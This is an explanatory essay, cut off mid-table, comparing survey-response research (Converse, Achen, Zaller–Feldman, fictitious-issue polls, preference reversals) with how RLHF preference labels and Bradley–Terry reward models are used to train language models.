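# What Survey Answers and Preference Labels Measure: Underlying Judgements or the Way the Question Was Asked

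## What survey answers and preference labels are used to measure

Survey answers and preference labels record what people chose when asked a question. Pollsters and social scientists collect survey answers to estimate attitudes, such as how much of the public favours a policy. Experimental philosophers, who study concepts with questionnaires, collect them to learn how people apply a word like "knowledge". AI developers train and compare chatbots using preference labels, in which a person marks one output of a language model as better than another. Nearly everyone who collects these choices treats them as evidence of an underlying judgement, and researchers have disputed for some sixty years how good that evidence is.

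### From a tick to a judgement

In an ordinary survey, a city council might send residents the statement "The city should spend more on its buses", with five boxes running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If a resident ticks "agree", the council's analyst records a 4 and reports one more supporter of bus spending.

Philosophers use thought-experiment questions to measure intuitions, which are judgements about whether a concept applies to an invented case. In one case, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He has not heard that someone stole the Buick, or that Jill has since bought a Pontiac, which is also American. Respondents choose whether Bob knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Bob has decent grounds for his belief, but it is true by luck. Since Edmund Gettier in 1963, philosophers have used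 such cases to argue that knowledge requires more than justified true belief. When a respondent ticks "only believes", the philosopher infers that the respondent does not count Bob's belief as knowledge.

Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 8* (2026), part of a course on training language models, uses two poems as an example of comparing chatbot replies. Lambert had asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets about a fish who finds wonders in a small round bowl (poem A). The other wrote a looser poem with a joke about the goldfish's three-second memory (poem B). Suppose an annotator, a person paid or asked to judge model outputs, picks A. The developer stores "A over B" and infers that the annotator found A the better poem.

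The analyst, the philosopher and the developer each have a response, which is the recorded answer, and infer from it the judgement they report. That inference can be wrong. The resident may have ticked "agree" because agreeing felt polite, and the annotator may have clicked on whichever poem was on the left. Much depends on the elicitation context, which is everything about how a question is asked that can affect the response, including the wording and order of the questions, the answer options, the instructions and the interface. If the bus statement included "even if taxes rise", some residents would probably answer differently, though they would have learned nothing new about buses.

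### Answer formats

The question about Jill's car is a forced choice, meaning that respondents must pick one of the listed options and cannot decline, declare a tie or add a qualification. The bus item uses an agreement scale, a graded set of options for showing how far respondents agree with a statement. Researchers often call it a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who introduced it in 1932. Philosophers use both formats. A review of *Advances in Experimental Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a series of studies in which participants read short stories and rated how strongly they agreed that the main character knew something. The experimenters varied a detail or two between stories, such as how much was at stake, and compared the ratings.

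Preference labelling can combine graded scales with forced choices. A common five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so an annotator who thinks the goldfish poems are equally good must still favour one. The eight-point scale is therefore graded for strength of preference but a forced choice for direction.

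Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers usually reduce the graded answer to a binary one before training, so "far better" and "a shade better" become the same label. That label shows only that the chosen reply was judged better than the alternative on the screen, and sometimes both are wrong.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. It is valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but is not a valid measure of weight.

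Preference labels can also be consistent without measuring what the developer intended. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that labels may not reflect genuine preferences, uses the example of "helpful", a word that appears in many labelling instructions. One annotator may read it as "informative", another as "emotionally supportive", and a third as "something I can act on". If the first annotator sees the same pair of replies on Monday and on Friday, she may well choose the same one both times, because she has a real and steady preference for informative replies. If the developer wanted emotional support for distressed users, her labels would be a highly reliable measure of something else, and repeating the question would not reveal the problem.

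Low reliability is a different problem. If the annotator's choice changes between Monday and Friday when nothing relevant has changed, a single label from her is poor evidence of any lasting preference, however she interpreted "helpful". Averaging many labels may help if the changes are random, but it doesn't correct a consistent error like that of the bathroom scales.

### From preference label to trained model

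Developers first train a language model to predict which words come next in a large body of text. Predicting text well does not by itself make the model a good assistant, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant way to make it one.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of the method, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which showed better behaviour, taking three to five seconds on average. They could also decline to choose, by marking the clips as equally good, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, which removed the pair from the data.

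Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test. The work then went in stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 training prompts.
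2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score meant to predict what the contractors would prefer.
3. The language model answered prompts from a dataset of 31,000 that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

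The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts words, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the last stage, that number replaces the contractor's judgement. The quality of the labels matters so much because the language model is trained towards whatever the reward model has learned from them. Developers normally add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because with enough training a language model will find answers that score well but read badly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the labels directly.

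Ouyang and colleagues used preference labels to evaluate InstructGPT as well as to train it. Labellers preferred its answers to those of an original GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests the labels reflected more than the quirks of 40 contractors, though Ouyang and colleagues called that experiment preliminary. They said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, rather than to "human values" at large.

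### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two replies. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. If A scores one point more than B, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is 0.5, a coin toss. Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the difference between two players' ratings estimates how often one will beat the other.

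Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from annotators' choices. It starts with some scores and gives each label a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is about 0.31 if she chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. An algorithm then adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap is almost exactly 1.

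The predicted probability that one reply is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their reward scores. Scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 102, so a reward score is not an absolute measure of how good a reply is. The statisticians Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state formally that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey that shares its title with Lambert's textbook.

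Fitting the formula to labels requires strong assumptions about the annotator. It treats her as if she attached one number to each reply and chose between replies according to the difference, with some randomness that shrinks as the difference grows. Differences also add up, so if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the formula predicts that she will choose A over C about 88% of the time. It cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu and colleagues note that the standard version also assumes every annotator has the same numbers.

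Under that last assumption, the formula returns a gap of 1 for two very different groups. The 73 out of 100 might come from 73 people who love rhyme and 27 who can't stand it, or from 100 people who each waver and would choose the couplets on roughly three days out of four.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the basic version because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answered at random, so the predicted probability that the human prefers the better clip can never exceed 95%, even when one clip is far better than the other.

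*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a deliberately minimal approximation that is useful because it gives a simple quantity to minimise. It does not claim that human values really are single numbers. The classical argument for representing a person's preferences by one number requires those preferences to meet certain conditions, such as not being circular. Lambert goes further, arguing that essentially none of these conditions hold in preference labelling, where preferences drift and depend on framing. These positions are closer than they sound, because a formula can predict choices tolerably well even if no annotator's preferences reduce to a single number. Its success at prediction is therefore weak evidence that they do.

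### Where human labels enter training in 2026

Besides human labels, developers now use AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons, and verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running code or comparing a sum with the known result.

In *Lecture 7* (2026), Lambert compares the use of human and AI-generated data at each stage of model development. Machine-written text has largely replaced human writing in the demonstrations that models learn to imitate. For preference data, academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably to human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but the benchmarks still need human judgements as a reference. Price explains much of the shift towards AI. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between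 one dollar and ten or more, and an AI label less than a cent. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact mix of human and AI data in the latest models. In the 2026 system card for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic confirms that it engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

Checkable rewards have become the main training signal for tasks whose answers can be checked. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a typical division of labour: rule-based programs check logic, code and instruction following, other models verify answers in science and mathematics, and a reward model trained on pairwise preference data scores tasks that no checker can settle. For those tasks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists two dominant kinds of feedback, preferences and rubrics, which are written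 criteria for grading an answer. Liu and colleagues regard checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback because a program cannot check some qualities, such as whether a reply is kind.

AI feedback does not remove the measurement problem either if developers want the AI judge to stand in for a human one. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but unbiased on the whole, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The claim about human labels is roughly what is in dispute.

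### Three questions about one label

Arguments over whether labels are "real preferences" tend to run three questions together.

People sometimes have a judgement before they are asked for it, and sometimes they don't. The resident who received the bus survey may have complained about the number 12 for years, or may never have thought about buses until the survey arrived. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a nonattitude, and an opinion formed while answering a constructed preference. The annotator who compared the goldfish poems can't have preferred one before reading them, and at most already had a general taste, such as a liking for rhyme.

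A response may fail to express even a firm judgement because the respondent makes a slip, misreads an instruction or isn't given the right option. For example, the annotator who thinks the poems are equally good cannot record that view on an eight-point scale with no tie.

A survey answer or preference label can express a different judgement from the one the researcher or developer wanted. For example, an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" faithfully reports how informative they think a response is, but the developer asked, or thought they had asked, how helpful it is.

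Any combination of answers is possible. A wine judge at a blind tasting has no prior opinion of glass number four, yet the score may be honest and what the organisers are paying for. Ghafouri and colleagues use a slightly different division. They say standard practice assumes that each person has a preference about a reply, that the labelling task validly captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the truth when people disagree. Their second assumption covers both expression and relevance, but their example of the word "helpful" is a good reason to separate the two, because the remedies differ. A missing tie option requires a new answer format, whereas finding an annotator with her own reading of "helpful" requires asking her what she took the word to mean.

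## The view that answers are noisy readings of real attitudes

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, interviewers from the University of Michigan asked the same group of Americans the same policy questions, and the answers matched poorly from one interview to the next. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the dispute that followed, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 over two years. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else, and 0 that the earlier answers didn't help predict the later ones. The political scientist Philip Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion on the issues and were answering more or less at random. His critics thought most people's opinions had hardly changed and the questions measured those opinions poorly.

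A vague question can by itself make a stable attitude look changeable. Suppose the resident from the bus survey has thought for years that the city should pay for later evening buses and otherwise leave the service alone. No box on the form matches that view. In March she takes "spend more" to mean "spend anything more" and ticks "agree". In September she takes it to mean a big increase and ticks "neither agree nor disagree". An analyst comparing the two forms would wrongly conclude that she had changed her mind.

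### Achen's correction for error

*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) built this idea into a statistical model. The model treats each recorded answer as the person's real opinion at the time plus a random error, and is used to estimate how much of the variation in answers comes from each. Two interviews aren't enough to do this, because a correlation of 0.4 between them might mean that the question measures opinions perfectly and people changed their minds a great deal, or that nobody changed their mind and the question measures opinions poorly.

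A third interview helps because real changes of opinion build up over time and random errors don't. Achen worked with variances and covariances, but a simplified version with correlations shows the logic. Let R be the question's reliability, here the share of the variance in answers that comes from real opinions. Let S be the correlation between people's real opinions at one interview and at the next. Then

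correlation between neighbouring interviews = R × S

correlation between first and third interviews = R × S × S

R appears once in each line because each correlation compares two answers and so contains the same amount of error. S appears twice in the second line because opinions have had two periods in which to change. If neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.40 and the first and third at 0.36, S is 0.36 / 0.40, or 0.9, and R is 0.40 / 0.9, or about 0.44. Opinions would then be very stable, and more than half of the variance in the answers would be error. If the question had measured opinions perfectly, the correlation between the first and third interviews would have dropped to 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16.

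In the Michigan data, however, correlations over four years were typically as high as those over two, according to Smith. Converse had also noticed this and agreed that few people were really changing their minds. He and Achen therefore differed only over where the randomness came from. Achen applied the correction and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions. Smith quotes him as writing, "Measurement error is primarily a fault of the instruments not the respondents."

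If the noise came from people without opinions, uninformed respondents should show more of it. Achen estimated the size of the error for each respondent and tried to predict it from the respondent's characteristics. These predicted it very weakly, which suggested to him that people differed little in how well they understood the questions. He also pointed out that Converse's questions had to be rewritten for congressmen, who would have found the simplistic wording hard to answer.

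The correction works only if the error at one interview does not predict the error at the next, errors are unrelated to opinions, and the amount of error is about the same each time. The simplified version also requires that new changes of opinion in one period be unrelated to those in the next. Achen conceded that errors could not be wholly unrelated to opinions, because an interviewer can only misrecord someone who strongly agrees as agreeing less. To see how much this mattered, he merged the answer categories into three, which should have made the problem worse, and got nearly identical results. He also thought it unlikely that some people looked stable merely because they agreed with everything, since giving liberal answers to both civil rights questions meant agreeing with one statement and disagreeing with the other, and people's positions on the two were fairly well correlated.

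A harder problem is that a model like this will fit almost any data from only three interviews, so a good fit is little evidence that the model is right. Three interviews give three correlations, and if stability may differ between the first two years and the next two, the model has three unknowns, so some solution will nearly always fit exactly. Feldman (1990), in *Measuring Issue Preferences*, used a panel with five interviews, which allowed a test. He found evidence for both Achen's reading and Converse's, and concluded that neither could adequately account for the data.

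Correcting for measurement error can also change conclusions about other subjects, such as how the news media affect opinion. When Bartels (1993) made this correction in *Messages Received*, people's existing opinions looked much more stable. For the news to shift such stable opinions as much as it did, the information it carried must have been roughly three times as distinctive as researchers had generally supposed.

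### Averaging many questions

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, tried to remove the noise by combining answers to many questions on the same subject. One badly worded question may push a respondent's answer up a little and another may push it down, but over many questions these errors largely cancel, leaving a clearer measure of the attitude.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, gives the size of the gain. If one question has reliability R, the average of k such questions has reliability

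kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For ten questions of reliability 0.4, that is 4 / 4.6, or about 0.87. If each answer is scaled to have a variance of 1, then 0.4 of that variance comes from the attitude and 0.6 from error. The attitude pushes all ten answers the same way, so its contribution to the variance of their total grows with the square of the number of questions, to 100 × 0.4 = 40. The errors are independent, so their contribution grows only in proportion to the number of questions, to 10 × 0.6 = 6. The attitude therefore accounts for 40/46 of the total's variance, or about 0.87. Most of the gain comes from the first few questions. Four questions already give a reliability of 0.73, and going from ten to twenty-five adds only about 0.07.

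Ansolabehere and colleagues used the American National Election Studies, academic surveys that sometimes return to the same people years later. They grouped questions into broad areas, such as government involvement in the economy and moral issues, and averaged the answers to many questions in each area to form a scale. One scale combined 25 economic questions that respondents answered in both 1992 and 1996. The scales became steadily more stable as questions were added, and were eventually almost as stable as party identification, whose correlation between interviews in these panels is typically 0.75 to 0.85. Like Achen, they found that political knowledge made only a modest difference to stability. The correlations for people with high and low knowledge differed by about 0.15 on average.

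Noise in a measure also weakens its correlation with other variables, multiplying it by the square root of the measure's reliability. If economic attitudes really correlated with the vote at 0.6, a single question with a reliability of 0.4 would correlate with it at only 0.38, while the ten-question average would correlate at 0.56. In models of presidential voting, Ansolabehere and colleagues found that the averaged scales had much more explanatory power than single questions, again close to that of party identification. They concluded that political scientists had underrated voters for decades by measuring each opinion with one question.

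But they had shown only that a person's broad outlook is stable. Someone can lean reliably to the left on economics and still waver over whether the city should buy more buses.

### Random utility and reward models

Economists explain choices in much the same way. In a random utility model, a person attaches a steady value to each option, but what decides the choice on a given occasion is that value plus a random disturbance. For the two goldfish poems:

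value of A on the day = u_A + e_A

value of B on the day = u_B + e_B

The annotator picks A if its total is higher.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) traces this set-up to Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1973, and shows how the Bradley–Terry formula follows from it. If the disturbances are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution. The chance that A beats B is then exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, with the u's as the reward scores.

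So a developer who trains a reward model in the standard way has already adopted Achen's view, perhaps unknowingly, and treats a surprising label as noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) illustrates how natural this assumption has become. In one experiment, the researchers drew 300,000 labels with Bradley–Terry noise, which made about a third of them differ from the noiseless ones. The trend they were testing persisted, though slightly less cleanly, and they suggested that the noise would average out with more samples. Noiseless labels existed in this experiment because the researchers had defined them, but the dispute is about whether anything similar exists for human annotators.

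Labels cannot show how much noise there is, either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise differ from prompt to prompt, so the probability of choosing A depends on the gap in value divided by the size of the noise. A gap of 1 with noise of 1 gives 73%, and so does a gap of 2 with noise of 2. If 73 of 100 labels favour the rhyming couplets, the annotators may have seen a large difference and judged carelessly, or seen a small one and judged carefully.

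The noise doesn't have to come from wavering by the annotator. Psychologists have often thought of it that way, but economists who follow McFadden mostly use it to represent influences on the choice that the analyst hasn't measured. In that case, the person choosing may not be wavering at all.

### What the error consists of

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, made a similar point against Achen. They wrote that error, by all estimates, makes up half or more of the variance in a typical attitude question, yet researchers knew very little about what it was or where it came from. They argued that "error" was therefore little more than another name for "unexplained variance", and that correcting for it created a "comfortable illusion" of fixed attitudes beneath the noise. They thought most people had conflicting views about most issues. Someone with conflicting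 views about buses will also give answers that vary around an average, and Achen's correction would count all of that variation as error.

Smith had already made a related complaint about John Pierce and Douglas Rose, two other critics of Converse. Once a researcher sharply distinguishes stable attitudes from mere responses, any variation in the responses looks like proof that they vary around an attitude, so the definition determines the conclusion before anyone looks at the data.

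The objection also applies to averaging. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, point out that averaging reduces random noise from any source, including ambivalence and ignorance, so greater stability can't show that the noise came from the questions. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, averaging four economic questions raised the correlation between interviews from 0.43 to 0.61. General political knowledge made little difference there, much as Achen would have predicted. But the correlation was 0.88 among respondents who knew, in both interviews, which presidential candidate stood to the left of the other on all four issues, and 0.36 among those who got none right. Across several panels, adding questions barely improved the stability of people who could place the parties or candidates on none of the issues, although it should have helped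 them if the noise came from the questions.

Freeder and colleagues also went back to the 25-question scale. The correlation was 0.52 for the least knowledgeable fifth of respondents and 0.86 for the most knowledgeable fifth, a gap of 0.34, which is much bigger than 0.15. The researchers estimated that between 20% and 40% of Americans hold stable views on a given economic policy.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the questions are to blame for everything, since a vague question should be vague for everybody. It is weaker evidence that the other respondents have no opinions. Averaging can only bring out something the questions have in common. A person might hold four firm opinions that don't follow a left-right pattern, and averaging her answers would gain nothing.

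Averaging does not remove errors that the questions share, just as averaging repeated weighings does not correct bathroom scales that read three kilos too high. Suppose that 0.4 of the variance in each answer comes from the attitude, 0.2 from a lasting habit of agreeing with statements, and 0.4 from noise specific to the question. If agreeing indicates the same attitude in all ten questions, averaging cuts the question-specific noise to 0.04 and leaves the other two parts unchanged. The ten-question scale then looks very reliable, with a correlation of about 0.94 between interviews if the attitude hasn't changed. But a third of the stable variance comes from the habit of agreeing, and adding more questions of the same kind would not remove it.

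### How defenders of stable attitudes reply

One reply is that shared errors are small when researchers test for them. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, a Finnish study, had people rate ten policy proposals twice within about three weeks, and varied the number of points on the scale and whether it ran from good to bad or from bad to good. On average, 76% of the variance was valid and 23% was random error, which leaves very little for the scale format and the habit of agreeing. The wording of the proposals stayed the same, so the study couldn't detect errors caused by it. Less politically sophisticated respondents also gave poorer answers, which fits badly with Achen's finding that people hardly differed.

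*Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* disputes the claim that only a well-informed minority has real opinions. It uses American panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and a technique that separates variation due to the issue from variation due to how the question was asked. It found that preferences were surprisingly stable in all three periods and at different levels of sophistication. Freeder and colleagues would presumably object that general sophistication is a poor proxy for knowing which positions go together.

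Direct evidence also shows that the design of a question affects the noise. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five surveys, each with three interviews, and found that it depended on several features of the question. For instance, questions with more answer options tended to be more reliable, which would be odd if the noise came only from people with nothing to report. However, the Finnish study found five-point scales generally better than eleven-point ones, so adding options doesn't always help.

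Defenders now say more than Achen did about what the error is, and they place more of it in the respondent. *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging* attributes random error in self-reports partly to ambiguity in the memories and other inner cues that people consult when answering. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, King (2025) reports a great deal of error when people choose between invented options, such as two candidates with different records. This task is similar to preference labelling. He recommends that researchers add one question to estimate how reliably people answer, then correct for the error. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), Jenke and King trace much of the instability to inherent human randomness, and find that it barely drops even when the questions are good and respondents know their own preferences.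 Their account keeps Achen's claim that opinions are stable but drops his explanation that vague questions cause the noise, because rewriting those questions would leave most of it in place.

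## The view that answers are often made up when the question is asked

Converse thought that many people in the Michigan interviews had no opinion on the issue and answered anyway. Other researchers think people usually have many thoughts about an issue, often conflicting, and put together an answer from the few that come to mind. On both views, people often make up their answers during the interview, but on the second view they base those answers on things they really believe.

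### Converse's coin-flippers

Converse reported in 1964 that, on a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. He estimated that 90% of members of Congress would have stayed on the same side, but Smith points out that he had no repeated interviews with them.

Answers were least stable on the statement that the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. Converse explained this with a model he called "black and white". In this model, some people have a firm opinion and never change it, and everyone else answers at random each time, so a changed answer never reflects a real change of mind.

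Suppose that 30 people in 100 have firm opinions and the other 70 answer as if flipping a coin. Between the first two interviews, half of those 70, or 35 people, will change sides. The remaining 65 people will give the same answer twice, 35 of them by luck. Everyone who changed sides was answering at random, so the model predicts a correlation of 0 between their second and third answers. Among the 65 who didn't change sides, it predicts a correlation of 30/65, or about 0.46.

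Converse calculated that the correlations for the power and housing question should be 0.00 and 0.47, and the actual correlations were 0.004 and 0.49. The model also explains why answers four years apart matched as well as answers two years apart, because in the model firm opinions never change and people who answer at random are as inconsistent after two years as after four.

He chose this question for the test because it was abstract and little had happened in those years to change anyone's mind about it. Other questions fitted less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had genuinely changed their opinions.

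Converse thought that each issue had its own public, and that most people were not indifferent to politics as a whole. Someone with no view on foreign aid might still care about civil rights. The public for the power and housing question was less than 20% of the electorate. Converse also found that people who had raised a particular controversy unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers on that issue, approaching the stability of party loyalty. This was his reply to anyone who blamed the wording, as Achen later did, because the same questions seemed to work well enough for people who cared about the subject.

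The people who supposedly answered at random had also turned down a chance to say they had no opinion. According to Smith, the interviewers told people that they didn't expect everyone to have an opinion, and asked whether they had one before asking what it was. Converse thought some people answered anyway to hide their ignorance or to oblige the interviewer.

Smith's main complaint is that Converse never settled what counts as a nonattitude. Converse's descriptions range from "no belief at all" to "very ad hoc feelings". A woman who has never thought about public housing, but who understands the question and reacts to it sincerely, would seem to have a nonattitude, even though her answer is hardly random.

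### Opinions about things that don't exist

Researchers can be sure that people have no prior opinion about something if the researchers invented it. In the best-known example, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati made up the Public Affairs Act of 1975. HuffPost's *Beware* reports that between 20% and 40% of Americans gave opinions on this and other fictitious or unknown laws. When Bishop's team added the option "haven't thought much about this issue" in one experiment, the share giving an opinion on the Act fell from 24% to 4%.

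These answers are often not random. Smith describes a study by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser that asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real but very obscure bill about bank regulation. Many people seem to have favoured the Act because they wanted to control inflation and it sounded like a way to do that. They had no opinion about the Act itself, but their opinion about inflation would probably have led them to give the same answer a month later.

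HuffPost and the polling company YouGov asked again about the invented Public Affairs Act in 2013. Only 15% of people gave an opinion when told that "some people" wanted to repeal it. Other respondents were told that President Obama wanted to repeal it, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. Among those told that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. In Britain, Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith likewise concluded in *Fictitious Issues Revisited* (2010) that people work out what an invented issue is probably about and answer in light of their party loyalties.

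Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, doubted that people put that much effort into their answers. They asked 1,288 adults in Germany whether their view of various organisations, six of which didn't exist, was mostly positive or mostly negative. Without a "don't know" button, about 85% of people rated the invented "Environmental Court", and about four in five of those ratings were favourable. Only about 40% rated the invented "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation", whose name doesn't indicate what it does. With the button, about 64% rated the court and about 8% rated the foundation.

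People took about three seconds per invented organisation on average, and faster answers were more likely to contain an opinion. Each second beyond a person's usual pace lowered the chance of an opinion by about a percentage point. Andersen and colleagues concluded that most of these opinions came from people answering with little effort rather than from puzzling over what the name might mean. But people can quickly see the word "environmental" and feel favourable towards the organisation, and the data fit this kind of quick reaction to the name better than either careful reasoning or random answering.

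The fictitious-issue studies support half of Converse's claim. A sizeable minority of people, and sometimes a majority, will give an opinion on something they have never heard of, especially if they see no easy way to decline. But the studies count against the other half of the claim, that such answers are random. Their not being random makes nonattitudes harder to detect, because answers that follow a cue in the question can be perfectly consistent from one interview to the next.

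### Answers built from whatever comes to mind

Zaller and Feldman built their alternative on what they called considerations. A consideration is any reason for favouring one side of an issue over the other, such as the thought of waste at the Pentagon when the question is about defence spending. They made three assumptions:

1. Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
2. People answer a question by averaging the considerations that are on their mind at that moment.
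3. Which considerations those are is partly a matter of chance, but people are more likely to think of things they have thought about recently.

If the resident answering the bus survey has ten considerations about bus spending, seven for it and three against, and each time answers on the basis of one drawn at random, she will say "against" 30% of the time. If she is asked twice, the chance that she says "for" and then "against" is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the reverse order is equally likely. She will therefore contradict herself 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected if she flipped a coin, even though her views haven't changed.

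Her answers are more stable when she thinks of more considerations. If she thinks of three different ones and goes with the majority, she will say "against" about 18% of the time and contradict herself about 30% of the time. If she thought of all ten, she would always say "for". Zaller and Feldman therefore expected people who follow politics closely to give more stable answers, because they have more considerations ready.

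Converse had thought about people with mixed feelings and dismissed them as an explanation for the power and housing answers. He argued that everyone without a firm opinion would have to be torn exactly 50–50, with nobody at 60–40 or 80–20, which he found absurd. But his correlations don't require that. Suppose half the population has seven considerations for and three against, the other half has the opposite, and everyone draws one at random at each interview. Then:

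- 42% of people change sides between the first two interviews.
- The correlation between any two interviews is 0.16, however far apart they are.
- Among people who changed sides, the correlation between the second and third interviews is 0, because each person is as likely to have gone from "for" to "against" as the other way.
- Among everyone else, it is about 0.28.

A population in which 16% hold firm opinions and 84% answer by coin flip would give the same four results. When the analyst knows only which side people took, Converse's test is good evidence that they weren't gradually changing their minds, but it can't distinguish people with no opinions from people with mixed ones.

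To tell them apart, researchers need to know what people were thinking. Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 study in which interviewers asked people about government job guarantees, public services and aid to black Americans, questioning 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Some respondents answered each question normally and then said what had gone through their minds. The others talked about the main ideas in the question before answering. Coders marked each remark as favouring one side, the other or neither.

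Of the respondents who explained their answers afterwards, 36% to 48% showed some ambivalence, depending on the issue. Of those who talked about the issue before answering, roughly 75% did. One teacher insisted in May on more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher seems to have had opinions but showed no sign of being torn in either interview, which was typical. Conflict between a person's remarks within one interview hardly predicted whether their answer would change, but conflict across the two interviews did.

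On aid to black Americans, 96% of the people whose explanations all pointed the same way took the same side both times, compared with 57% of those whose explanations were evenly balanced, a group of only seven. Some of this pattern may be an illusion, because people can justify almost any answer they have just given. In choice-blindness experiments, they even defend choices they never made. If someone's answer changes for no reason, the justification will change with it. The people who talked before answering are therefore a better test, and the pattern was weaker among them, at 88% and 57% on the same issue. Zaller and Feldman attributed the weaker pattern mostly to errors in coding the remarks.

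They found further support in a study of question order by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues. Earlier questions shifted answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they cared about, but didn't shift other people's answers. That is what should happen if earlier questions bring particular considerations to mind.

Talking about a question before answering it was also supposed to make answers more stable, by bringing more considerations to mind, but this prediction failed too. Among the people who knew least about politics, answers on job guarantees had a correlation of 0.45 from one interview to the next for those who talked first and 0.68 for those who simply answered. The comparison wasn't fair, because only the second group had heard an explicit "no interest" option, which many of the least informed took. But Zaller and Feldman admitted that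 the effect might be real. The psychologist Timothy Wilson had found that asking people for their reasons can make their answers less reliable, perhaps because they seize on reasons that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings.

The model also leaves out opinions that people form once and then remember. Someone may decide that she dislikes a politician, forget why, and report the dislike accurately for years. Zaller and Feldman accepted that this happens with judgements of people, but thought policy questions were too numerous and too obscure for it to be common. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) objects instead that even accounts of this kind treat respondents as automatic systems and not as people taking part in a conversation.

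### Preference reversals

The psychologist Paul Slovic went further than Zaller and Feldman. In his account of constructed preference, the way a question is asked helps determine which preference a person forms, even when the options stay the same. The main evidence comes from gambling.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets with a similar average payoff. One, the P bet, offered a high probability of winning a small amount. The other, the $ bet, offered a lower probability of winning a larger amount. For example:

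| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

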